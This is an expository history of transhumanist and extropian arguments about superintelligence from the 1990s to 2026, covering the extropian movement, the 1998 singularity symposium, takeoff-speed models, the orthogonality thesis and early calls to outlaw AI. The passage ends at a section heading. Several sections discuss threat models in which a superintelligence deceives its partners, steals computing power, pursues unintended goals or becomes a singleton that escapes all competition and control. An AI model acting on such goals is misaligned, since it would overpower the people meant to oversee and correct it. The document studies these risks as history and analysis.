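# Transhumanists and extropians on superintelligence: the arguments over risk, open development and bans, 1990s to 2026

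## Who the transhumanists and extropians were

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human bodies and minds. The extropians were its libertarian wing, a small, mainly American movement that grew from 1988 around a magazine, and later an institute in California and an e-mail list. On that list they argued through the 1990s about superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field of thought. They never agreed about it, and people who once posted to the list have since called for building such minds quickly, building them in the open, and banning them worldwide.

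### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and went to Oxford in the mid-1980s to study philosophy, politics and economics. According to The Observer (1995), while there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, in which the dead are frozen in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He chose the surname More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". He went to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Bell there, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics.

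The two men published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September of that year. They made fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a half-admiring, half-appalled portrait of the movement. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who appears later in this report as the main advocate of building AI openly. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space, uploading and "alternative social systems", and had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

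Accounts differ on when the Extropy Institute began, but 1990 seems the best-supported date. It comes from the Institute's own *Support our future*, the 2006 letter in which its president, the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, announced its closing. She names More and Bell as the founders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 1992 in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), while Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* says the Institute lasted seventeen years, which would mean it began in 1989. The mailing list dates from 1991, according to More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997). The first of five "Extro" conferences followed in 1994, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the second.

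The movement was small. Long afterwards, Max More recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started the Institute with no money. Membership cost $30 a year in 1997. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the members as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Bostrom thought the Institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He remembered Robin Hanson, an economist, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as being among the thoughtful regulars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, was one of the younger participants and one of the most vocal. Goertzel also counted the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the well-known names behind the movement. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on extrapolating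 exponential growth in computing power and other technologies.

### What the Extropian Principles asked for

In July 1996 More posted the movement's statement of values to the list, because many newer subscribers had probably never read it. The five values in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

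Progress, in this text, means removing limits, from the human lifespan to politics, and then spreading into space. Self-direction means that each person weighs the risks of experimenting on their own body and mind and accepts the consequences. More wrote that extropians would "vigorously resist" anyone who used the state to impose a judgment about whether such experiments were safe. He was thinking of drugs and life extension, where the person who takes the risk is also the one who suffers if it goes wrong. His argument about authority was familiar from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about a society is scattered among its members, and market prices gather more of it than any planner could, so "no group of experts can understand and control the endless complexity" of an economy.

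More did allow for danger. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and in the same sentence refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". But he listed artificial intelligence as one of many useful technologies, and he expected people to merge with their machines. He did not discuss the possibility that a machine might have goals of its own.

Accounts differ on how libertarian the extropians were. Goertzel thought the vast majority wanted the total or near-total abolition of government, though he was writing a polemic and gave no count. Reason, a libertarian magazine with no motive to play the connection down, noted that the Institute formally held no political philosophy and merely attracted many libertarians. Bostrom wrote that More started out plainly libertarian and later drew back, and the successive drafts of the Principles support this. The 1996 text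 describes humanity evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a market order. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (October 1998) announced that he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". In the new version, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) dropped the passage on democracy, declined to treat any economic structure as an ultimate end, and narrowed his objection from "central control" by experts to "coercive central control".

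He softened one sentence again five years later. In 1998 he wrote, "More dangerous than bad ideas is the coercive suppression of bad ideas." In *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), he wrote that coercive suppression "can be as dangerous" as the ideas themselves. Every draft kept the hostility to compulsion, which is the part that matters for the later disputes about AI.

### The World Transhumanist Association

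On 2 February 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, used the extropians' list to invite people to join a new organisation, the World Transhumanist Association. He wrote that it aimed at "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and would also make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). The founding mission statement therefore included risk, which the extropians had treated mostly as something a sound optimist overcomes.

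Bostrom founded the association with David Pearce, a British utilitarian who campaigns mainly to abolish suffering in humans and animals. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to avoid the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. It became properly organised after 2001, when the members elected James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, as secretary. Hughes was on the left of the movement and wanted democratic governments to regulate new technologies and share out their benefits. By about 2005 the association had roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

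The extropians and the World Transhumanist Association cooperated. More contributed to the association's founding FAQ, and in the 1998 Principles he thanked Bostrom for comments on the drafts. When the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, Vita-More wrote that its mission was "essentially completed" and recommended one idea to its followers, More's proactionary principle, which starts from a presumption of freedom to innovate. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* records that the World Transhumanist Association took the name Humanity+ in 2008. More's essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* is now on the Humanity+ website.

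### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly is older than either group. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

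Good defined the machine as one that beats people at everything, so it must also beat them at designing machines. The definition doesn't settle how fast machines would improve. One round of redesign might take an hour or ten years, and each round might gain less than the one before. Good also required the machine to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition Bostrom left out when he quoted the passage in his history. Most of the later argument about risk is over whether anyone can meet that condition.

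In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this point the singularity, because greater-than-human intelligence would make further change too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs.

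Transhumanists disagreed about Vinge's forecast of a singularity. In the 1996 Principles, More wrote that "some of us" expected it, but he dropped the remark in 1998. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected no sudden change. By then, Hanson and others had replied to Vinge at length on the list.

Three more terms come up constantly.

- A *seed AI* is a program designed to improve its own design over and over until it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky proposed to write a moderately intelligent one that could alter its own code, and to let it do the rest. It is Good's argument turned into an engineering plan.
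- *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence built so that its goals stay good for people while it improves itself. The hard word is "stay", since a program that rewrites itself could also rewrite its goals.
- *Uploading* means copying a human mind into a computer. As Bostrom describes it, one would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run the whole on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree over whether the original person would survive the procedure.

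### Danger, access and the law

The extropians and their successors have disputed how dangerous superintelligence is, who should have access to the work on it, and whether the law should stop it. These are separate questions, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A person can think that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a ban, believing that it would leave the work to whoever ignores it. Another can want the code kept secret for profit, even while thinking the danger is slight.

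More's Principles give reasons to favour open AI development and to oppose bans. If no group of experts can understand a society, no committee can know in advance which AI projects are safe, or what the world would lose by stopping them. More also held in 1998 that many simultaneous experiments, which he called "social parallel processing", work better than a single central plan. That favours having many laboratories and publishing their results so that outsiders can find mistakes. He opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", which would include an agency with authority to forbid research worldwide.

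Good's argument is a problem for each of these answers. People can learn by experiment only if they survive the failures and get another try. If the first ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone within weeks, its makers' rivals have no time to correct the error. More had defended a system in which people may try any idea "with the consent of those involved", which works well for smart drugs. But a machine that could end the human era involves everybody, and nobody has asked for their consent. The worry about concentrated power also applies to a superintelligence, since it, or whoever directs it, might hold more power than any government ever has.

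The extropian case for openness depends largely on how fast machines improve. It mostly holds if they improve slowly and in many places at once, because markets, competitors and courts can then respond as they have to other technologies. But if one machine quickly pulls ahead, extropians have to give up either their politics or their belief that superintelligence is near, or find a reason to expect that it will be kind.

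Another response was not to mind if machines left humans behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an extropian hero, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that the social effects of intelligent robots hardly mattered, because humans would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but thought the remark contradicted More's talk of benevolence, and he considered that contradiction the movement's core weakness. To fear superintelligence, a person must believe both that it is coming and that human survival matters more than the progress of intelligence as such. Most extropians had a reason to hold the second belief, because they wanted to live for centuries themselves.

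### The surviving archives

Much of the evidence for what transhumanists and extropians thought comes from their own mailing list posts. The public archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. Together, the original list and its successor, extropy-chat, account for about 256,000 messages over twenty years.

The archive starts in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, so the first five years are missing. The gap was partly deliberate, because the early list was private. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that forwarding a message required the writer's permission, and that one advantage of this was that people could speak without their employers hearing of it. He concluded that "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost". More (1996) confirmed that no archive existed for those years. Yudkowsky (1999) compared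 the gap to the burning of the Library of Alexandria when he discovered it. More (1999) told him to relax, because he had kept practically all of the messages himself. More's copy is still not part of the public archive.

A few records from the private years survive elsewhere. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded to another mailing list a count of 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet period in May and June 1994. The archive's folder for August 2000 has 1,633 messages. A LessWrong user, Deku-shrub, has also pieced together most issues of the magazine from 1988 to 1996.

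Anyone can check exactly what was posted under a given name after July 1996, and who objected. The dates need some care, because a wrongly set clock could give a message the wrong year. That same August 2000 folder supposedly runs until February 2036. The names need care too, because subscribers could join through anonymous remailers, as Freeman pointed out.

The mailing list messages are very good evidence of how Yudkowsky or Bostrom changed his mind, much better than anyone's memoirs, but poor evidence of what transhumanists in general believed. The posters were self-selected, liked to argue, wrote English and had internet access in the 1990s. Nobody polled the subscribers who read without posting, and a hundred messages expressing the same view may have come from only three people.

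Influence is even harder to judge from the posts. In his comment for Roots of Progress, More answered the charge that the extropians had accomplished little by crediting people from the community with creating Bitcoin and developing AI and neural networks. The archive can show that a person was on the list and what he argued there, but the posts seldom show whether he would have done the same work without the list.

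## The 1998 debate on how fast superintelligence would change the world

Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that superhuman machines might overturn every rule of human life within a month or two of their arrival, or even a day or two. Robin Hanson wanted someone to defend that timing. He thought people had talked about the singularity endlessly without staying on any one point long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, was invited but did not comment. Max More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote comments within the 1,500-word limit that Hanson had mentioned to the list in August (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge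 Singularity Discussion*).

Few of the thirteen doubted that machines would one day outthink people. In *Singularity*, which opened the discussion on the list, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would put few limits on what our descendants might achieve in a billion years. Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

Vinge argued that the change would be fast by analogy with the earlier step from natural selection to human thought. Natural selection is slow because it tests designs by letting animals live or die. People adapt several orders of magnitude faster because they can test ideas in their heads. Vinge expected computers to run such tests faster than brains can, so the next speed-up should seem almost instantaneous to people.

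Hanson summarized this as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he thought history contradicted it twice. Progress had quickened enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. Computers had then become vastly faster over the twentieth century, but progress had barely quickened. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers still made up too small a share of the world's thinking power for anyone to notice their effect, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if so, the calculation suggested a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge.

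### Do the easy improvements run out?

In his comment for the symposium, Hanson described a common picture of the explosion, in which an engineer makes itself 1% smarter and can then make the next 1% improvement a little sooner. If the task never gets harder, its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

Suppose the first 1% gain in intelligence takes a time T, and each later gain takes T divided by the engineer's current intelligence, which starts at 1. The steps then take T, T/1.01, T/1.01² and so on. The total never exceeds 101T, even with infinitely many gains. If T is a week, the explosion is over in less than two years.

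Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. If each 1% gain is 2% harder than the one before, each step takes 1.02/1.01 times as long as the last, or about 1% longer. The engineer keeps getting smarter, but only at a roughly constant rate.

| Each 1% gain is harder than the last by | First doubling of intelligence takes | Second doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51T | 25T | Infinite by about 101T |
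| 1% | 70T | 70T | Steady exponential growth |
| 2% | 100T | 200T | Roughly straight-line growth |

The speed of self-improvement depends on whether difficulty rises faster or slower than ability, and a change of one percentage point is enough to turn explosive growth into slow progress. Nobody in 1998 had measured either rate for a machine that redesigns itself.

Hanson had evidence about people. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the return on further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. His best example was the chip industry, where design software had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips kept improving at the same pace because the designs had also become harder. He also argued that a faster or cleverer mind lowers the cost of some kinds of work once,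 which makes the world richer but need not permanently raise its growth rate.

Yudkowsky had published a cruder version of the explosion argument, and Hanson quoted it to the list. Computer speeds were doubling every two years. If machines did the research, Yudkowsky argued, their first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so computing power would become infinite about four years after they started. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and that no one would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky said he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that his real argument was about better thinking rather than faster thinking.

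That distinction is fair, and it limits what Hanson's examples can prove, because human brains of a fixed design made the improvements in all of them. The examples show that problems get harder as people solve them, but not how quickly a mind would get better at solving problems if it could rewrite the part of itself that solves them.

### More's surge and Yudkowsky's snap

Vinge had found that most audiences resisted the idea of human-level AI, and that those who accepted it usually took superintelligence for granted. More had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He found it even harder to believe that its arrival would change everything within weeks.

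More argued that speeding up a mind does not make it cleverer, borrowing Vinge's point that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. A sped-up human would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Human scientists had not worked out how to build anything smarter than themselves, and More saw no reason why a machine with human-level intelligence should do better. He thought great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

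His doubt about the effects on the world came from economics. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligence would need money to change anything, as well as the cooperation of people and companies that move at their own pace. Businesses had owned computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to rise visibly. So even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he thought its effects would spread gradually.

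Max More assumed that a superintelligence would have to bargain for what it needed. He did not consider one that stole computing power or deceived its partners. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). His argument is strong if a superintelligence has no such short cuts, and it fits how slowly large organisations replace their software.

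In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. He was nineteen, and the page he wrote in reply is more careful than his reputation from those years suggests.

Yudkowsky described an AI by its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to it, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. An increase in intelligence lets the AI improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again. The process keeps itself going as long as each round yields at least as large a gain as the one before. If the gains shrink, the AI stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. Hanson's problem of the 1% gains has the same threshold.

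Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come early, while the AI could tune its parts but did not understand how they fitted together. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules, had stalled at that stage. After it, he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would take the AI from below human level to above it. He thought a machine with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would also keep a computer's speed and accuracy. It would be like the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue inside his head, able to wonder about a move and check a million positions in the same instant.

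He also strengthened More's argument before answering it, adding that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier that stops any mind. He replied that the human brain can't redesign itself. Genes and a fixed process of growth wire it, so the level people reached through evolution is little evidence of where a self-designing mind would stop. He still conceded repeatedly that More could be right, and that an AI might stay at human level for years. He thought ten years was the upper limit, but gave no calculation for it.

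Yudkowsky said much less about money and institutions. He expected nanotechnology to let a superintelligence do without them, and he trusted Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist, on this point. He was bolder on the list, where he said he thought he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow, he thought, between an hour and a year later.

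### Bostrom's three claims and the park benches

The debate was confused partly because people used the word "singularity" for several predictions. Bostrom separated three, and one can be true without the others. Verticality is the claim that technological change will become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can predict what the world will be like after the singularity.

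Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. He was unsure whether a singularity would be unpredictable, and disliked making unpredictability part of the definition. He had told the list a year earlier that a singularity defined as the end of prediction would vanish for anyone who found a way to predict. The idea also discouraged effort, because people who cannot foresee any consequence of what they do now have no reason to try to make the change go well.

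Bostrom thought people could foresee quite a lot. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. What it did with the matter it reached would depend on its values, which people could influence because they would build it. A forecaster could list the goals that the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each goal would set the future on a separate course, which Bostrom called a track, ending in a universe arranged to contain as much as possible of what the superintelligence valued.

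Bostrom also argued that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily see through a foolish goal and choose a worthier one. People may sometimes do so, but a machine need not have human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches". Intelligence would help such a machine find materials and make benches quickly, but would give it no reason to lose interest in them. Bostrom later named this separation of intelligence from goals the orthogonality thesis, and it is now a standard premise of arguments that AI is dangerous.

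In 1998 Bostrom already believed that a superintelligence wouldn't correct its own goals, but this hardly alarmed him. His only reservation about a superintelligence devoted to making park benches was that he couldn't think why anyone would want to build one. He granted that a machine might end up with values nobody intended, but said this would take a serious mistake, and that otherwise it would have its creators' values and keep them. He assumed that people would get the goals right the first time, and gave no reason to think that such mistakes would be rare. The later worry is that builders will ask for something sensible and get the equivalent of park benches, because what they put into the machine differs from what they meant. Bostrom's premise makes this frightening, because the machine wouldn't correct the error itself.

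Yudkowsky then believed nearly the opposite. He held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so a mind that kept improving would shed any arbitrary goal its makers had imposed and keep only goals it could justify. He put the chance at 85% that this became certain above some level of intelligence. He thought even trying to impose a goal was extremely dangerous, and he admitted that the ultimate good might involve taking humanity apart for its atoms. Bostrom's view prevailed on this point, and Yudkowsky adopted it. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete", and he eventually called for a halt to the work he had once hoped to lead.

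A machine whose goal is to make benches matters far more if change is fast, because one machine could then get far enough ahead of all the others to become a "singleton". Bostrom defined this term during the open discussion as a power that faces no external competition. A singleton's values, whatever they are, will determine the future. If thousands of machines improve together instead, the bench-maker is a nuisance that the others can contain.

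Sandberg doubted that any technology would give its first owner that kind of lead. The United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and still could not stop others from building them. To dominate, an owner would have to be unstoppable, able to detect every rival project and willing to use force against desperate opponents. As knowledge grows, a project needs more kinds of specialist, so a small group can't easily get ahead in everything. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing on its own would be somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that question ten years later.

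### Vinge's bets

Nearly all of Vinge's critics had attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and he conceded a good deal to them. He said that he had come to see more merit in a "level-headed view" like Hanson's, and he now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He conceded nothing on speed, but he wrote to More that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

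On 15 September he ranked the possibilities for the list, though he said it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from large numbers of small networked processors. He ranked no singularity second, on the grounds that programmers would never learn to manage very complex systems. Two gentler routes tied for third: computers amplifying the intelligence of individual people, and "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines merging into a single global organism.

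Vinge, who made the singularity famous, thought that if it didn't come quickly, it most probably wouldn't come at all. He invented a law to describe a world without one, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold improvement in computers would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. He did not claim the law was true, but it is another form of Hanson's objection, and Vinge ranked its consequence, no singularity, as the second most likely outcome.

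He also named signs to watch for. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept specifying exactly what a system should do, and on the singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology. Another sign would be that the best research organisations no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

Hanson gave up in mid-September, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast the changes would come. Yudkowsky had already offered to supply the analysis because Vinge was busy. Hanson's complaint was fair to Vinge, who had offered only an analogy and a ranking, but less fair to Yudkowsky, who had proposed a mechanism, though without numbers.

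### The wall and the surge, 2002

More discussed the subject again with Ray Kurzweil in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He distinguished two ideas of a singularity, a wall beyond which nobody can predict and a runaway AI that leaves people behind, from his own idea of a surge, a historically brief passage to a posthuman condition. He expected the surge between 2020 and 2100, probably around the middle of the century. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the singularity in about 2045, and he noted that their dates might be only five years apart.

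They disagreed more about why. In Kurzweil's model, computing power rises in proportion to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the computing power available. The result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which Kurzweil called a double exponential, but computing power never becomes infinite in either case.

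Hans Moravec objected by e-mail in 1999 that inventions multiply one another's effects. A method that halves the work and a chip that runs twice as fast together give a fourfold gain. If computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, the equations reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that this assumption was too optimistic, but the result is the same if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge. Kurzweil concluded that whether growth reaches infinity or stays finite depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

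In a later survey of growth models, Sandberg found a weakness in Kurzweil's own version, which assumed that spending on computers grew at a fixed rate regardless of what the computers achieved. If better technology makes the world richer and the world then buys more computers, Kurzweil's equations also run to infinity. Models like these are poor evidence for either side, because a modeller can get a wall or a surge by changing an assumption that nobody knows how to check.

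More did not dispute the mathematics, but he doubted that people would keep up with the pace it implied. He worked with businesses adopting new software, and said that projects to manage customer relations often failed because companies didn't change their procedures or incentives to suit. He expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He could not say how long this would delay the transition, but guessed that it might be two years or twenty.

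More added that these obstacles might last until very near the end and then disappear, once technology could change the habits of mind that had caused them. Kurzweil's curves might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages. This was a large concession, because a surge that is slow for decades and then sudden leaves little more time at the end than the singularity he had rejected.

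### One project or a whole economy, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared at the time. By then they disagreed more about where the change would start than about how fast the world might change.

Hanson had never believed that growth would stay slow permanently. According to Sandberg's survey, he had modelled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each shift to a new period was quick by the standards of the one before it. Hanson thought that another shift could come this century, and in his model an economy with intelligent machines doubled in months. He expected the whole world to take part, with firms trading and copying one another's advances.

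In his essay *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asks the reader to imagine deciding whether to invest in a company called UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes a group of them improves very quickly together. These bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in history that had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool proposes to start one in private, keeping its best tools to itself and using them to build better ones until it is strong enough to take over the world. Hanson thought an investor should be very sceptical, because everyone outside the company would also be improving their tools and trading them.

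Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's engineers would still have ordinary brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it used to make improvements, which no firm had ever been able to do. He replied to the objection about easy improvements by pointing to human evolution. Natural selection had turned an ape's brain into a human one without taking longer and longer over each step, so gains in intelligence evidently didn't become steeply harder over that range. One project might therefore find the right design and outgrow everybody else.

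In 1998 Hanson told the list that progress in AI seemed to need lots of little insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. He thought intelligence depended much less on a few deep ideas about design. If he was right, no single project could gather enough of the little insights before the rest of the world did.

*Against the singularity hypothesis (2022)*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, brought Hanson's doubts into academic philosophy. It argues that the idea of rapid self-improvement rests on implausible assumptions about growth, which neither Bostrom nor the philosopher of mind David Chalmers had justified. Vinge (2005), by contrast, still argued in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that if computing kept improving exponentially for a few more decades, minds more creative and intelligent than people should be expected.

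### The argument since 2025

In 2025, 27 years after the symposium, Max More still believed that the brakes he had described would slow the change. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In the August essay he distinguished accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, much as Bostrom had, and asked whether people could keep the acceleration while avoiding the other two.

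One reader doubted that there was any acceleration to maintain, writing that American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% in the next 35 years. Someone, apparently More, replied that the economy indeed showed no trend towards faster growth, but that many believers in the singularity expected a sudden break, so the lack of a past trend could not refute them. The same writer said that AI might change the trend but that there was "so far" no sign of it.

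There are now plenty of signs inside the AI companies. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported from a securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Vinge's signs from 1998 have held up well. Engineers now train the strongest systems on data and often can't predict what those systems will do, which is close to the biological style he described. Anthropic, whose model leads about a quarter of its research, has also begun to escape the shortage of researchers.

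These figures need some discounting. Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. The amount of code also measures effort rather than progress. The chip engineers in Hanson's example produced far more design work than their predecessors but did not speed up Moore's law.

Even taken at face value, the 26% figure need not mean much faster research. If everything Claude leads took no time at all, which is a generous assumption, and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would run 1/0.74 times as fast, a gain of about 35%. If the machines' share rose to 90%, the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred. The slow parts hold back the fast ones, as More said, until hardly any slow parts are left. By this simple calculation, progress would be a surge for most of the way and something like Yudkowsky's snap at the end, unless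 the problems get harder as fast as the research speeds up.

Judgement may be one part of research that stays slow. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults in small models, with methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But when Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, the best model agreed with the experts only 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and they estimated that people would score 77%. Experiments also still take time to run, as More pointed out in 1998.

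So far the wider economy has behaved as More and Hanson expected. Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Several rival companies are improving their models at the same time with enormous amounts of outside money, and no single Manhattan Project-style effort has overtaken them. Yudkowsky's forecast of an hour to a year looks badly wrong about how the change would begin. But More expected the habits of customers, managers and consumers to slow change, and an AI laboratory improving its own models depends on few of those people. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is faster than businesses adopt new software. Slow change in the economy is therefore weak evidence that AI research is also moving slowly.

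### Time to correct mistakes

Most safety rules for cars, drugs and aircraft came after accidents, when investigators found the cause and governments changed the rules. Suppose one such round takes two years for AI. If the transition from human-level to superhuman machines takes twenty years, there is time for ten rounds, and people can start with poor rules and finish with decent ones. If it takes a month, there is no time for even one, so the first machine's goals and safeguards must already be right. Bostrom's confidence that creators would get the values they chose is therefore a huge gamble unless the transition is slow enough for them to try again.

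Hanson's scenario is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the economy doubled every month, a law that took two years to pass would come 24 doublings late. It still leaves room to correct mistakes, since no single project would control the outcome and rivals who wanted to survive could watch and restrain one another. Governments might then do better to prevent a monopoly than to guard against one runaway machine. Yudkowsky's view implies nearly the opposite, because each additional competitor is another chance for someone to build that machine.

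Vinge's worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, spying on each other and taking ever larger risks in the final hours. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The speed in this scenario is partly a choice, because both countries hurry for fear of losing.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that in 2025 forecast disaster from AI, now wants governments to choose a different course. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks superintelligence can be slowed but not prevented, and proposes delaying it until 2040 so that the world can prepare. Max More expected companies, customers and human habit to slow change without any deliberate effort, but the AI Futures Project thinks someone will have to slow it deliberately.

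## Early transhumanist calls to outlaw or regulate AI, 2000 to 2007

Some transhumanists wanted to slow AI as early as 2000. In March of that year, subscribers to the Extropians list argued over whether anyone could or should outlaw it, and by 2002 one of them was calling for a ban on the most dangerous research. These transhumanists hoped to live for centuries and to upload themselves, and they wanted to stop AI largely because it might kill them before they could.

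In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, posted on 12 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened an old argument with a poster who signed himself D. den Otter. A few hours later Yudkowsky brought the word "outlaw" into the dispute, telling the list that he was worried by "the part where Otter wants to outlaw AI". Den Otter denied wanting this the same day, writing that "outlawing never stopped anything". He thought he had said AI should be "curbed", and he had not meant that the state should do it. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address in 2001, was the first transhumanist in these threads who plainly wanted a ban.

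### Why den Otter and Leitl trusted no design

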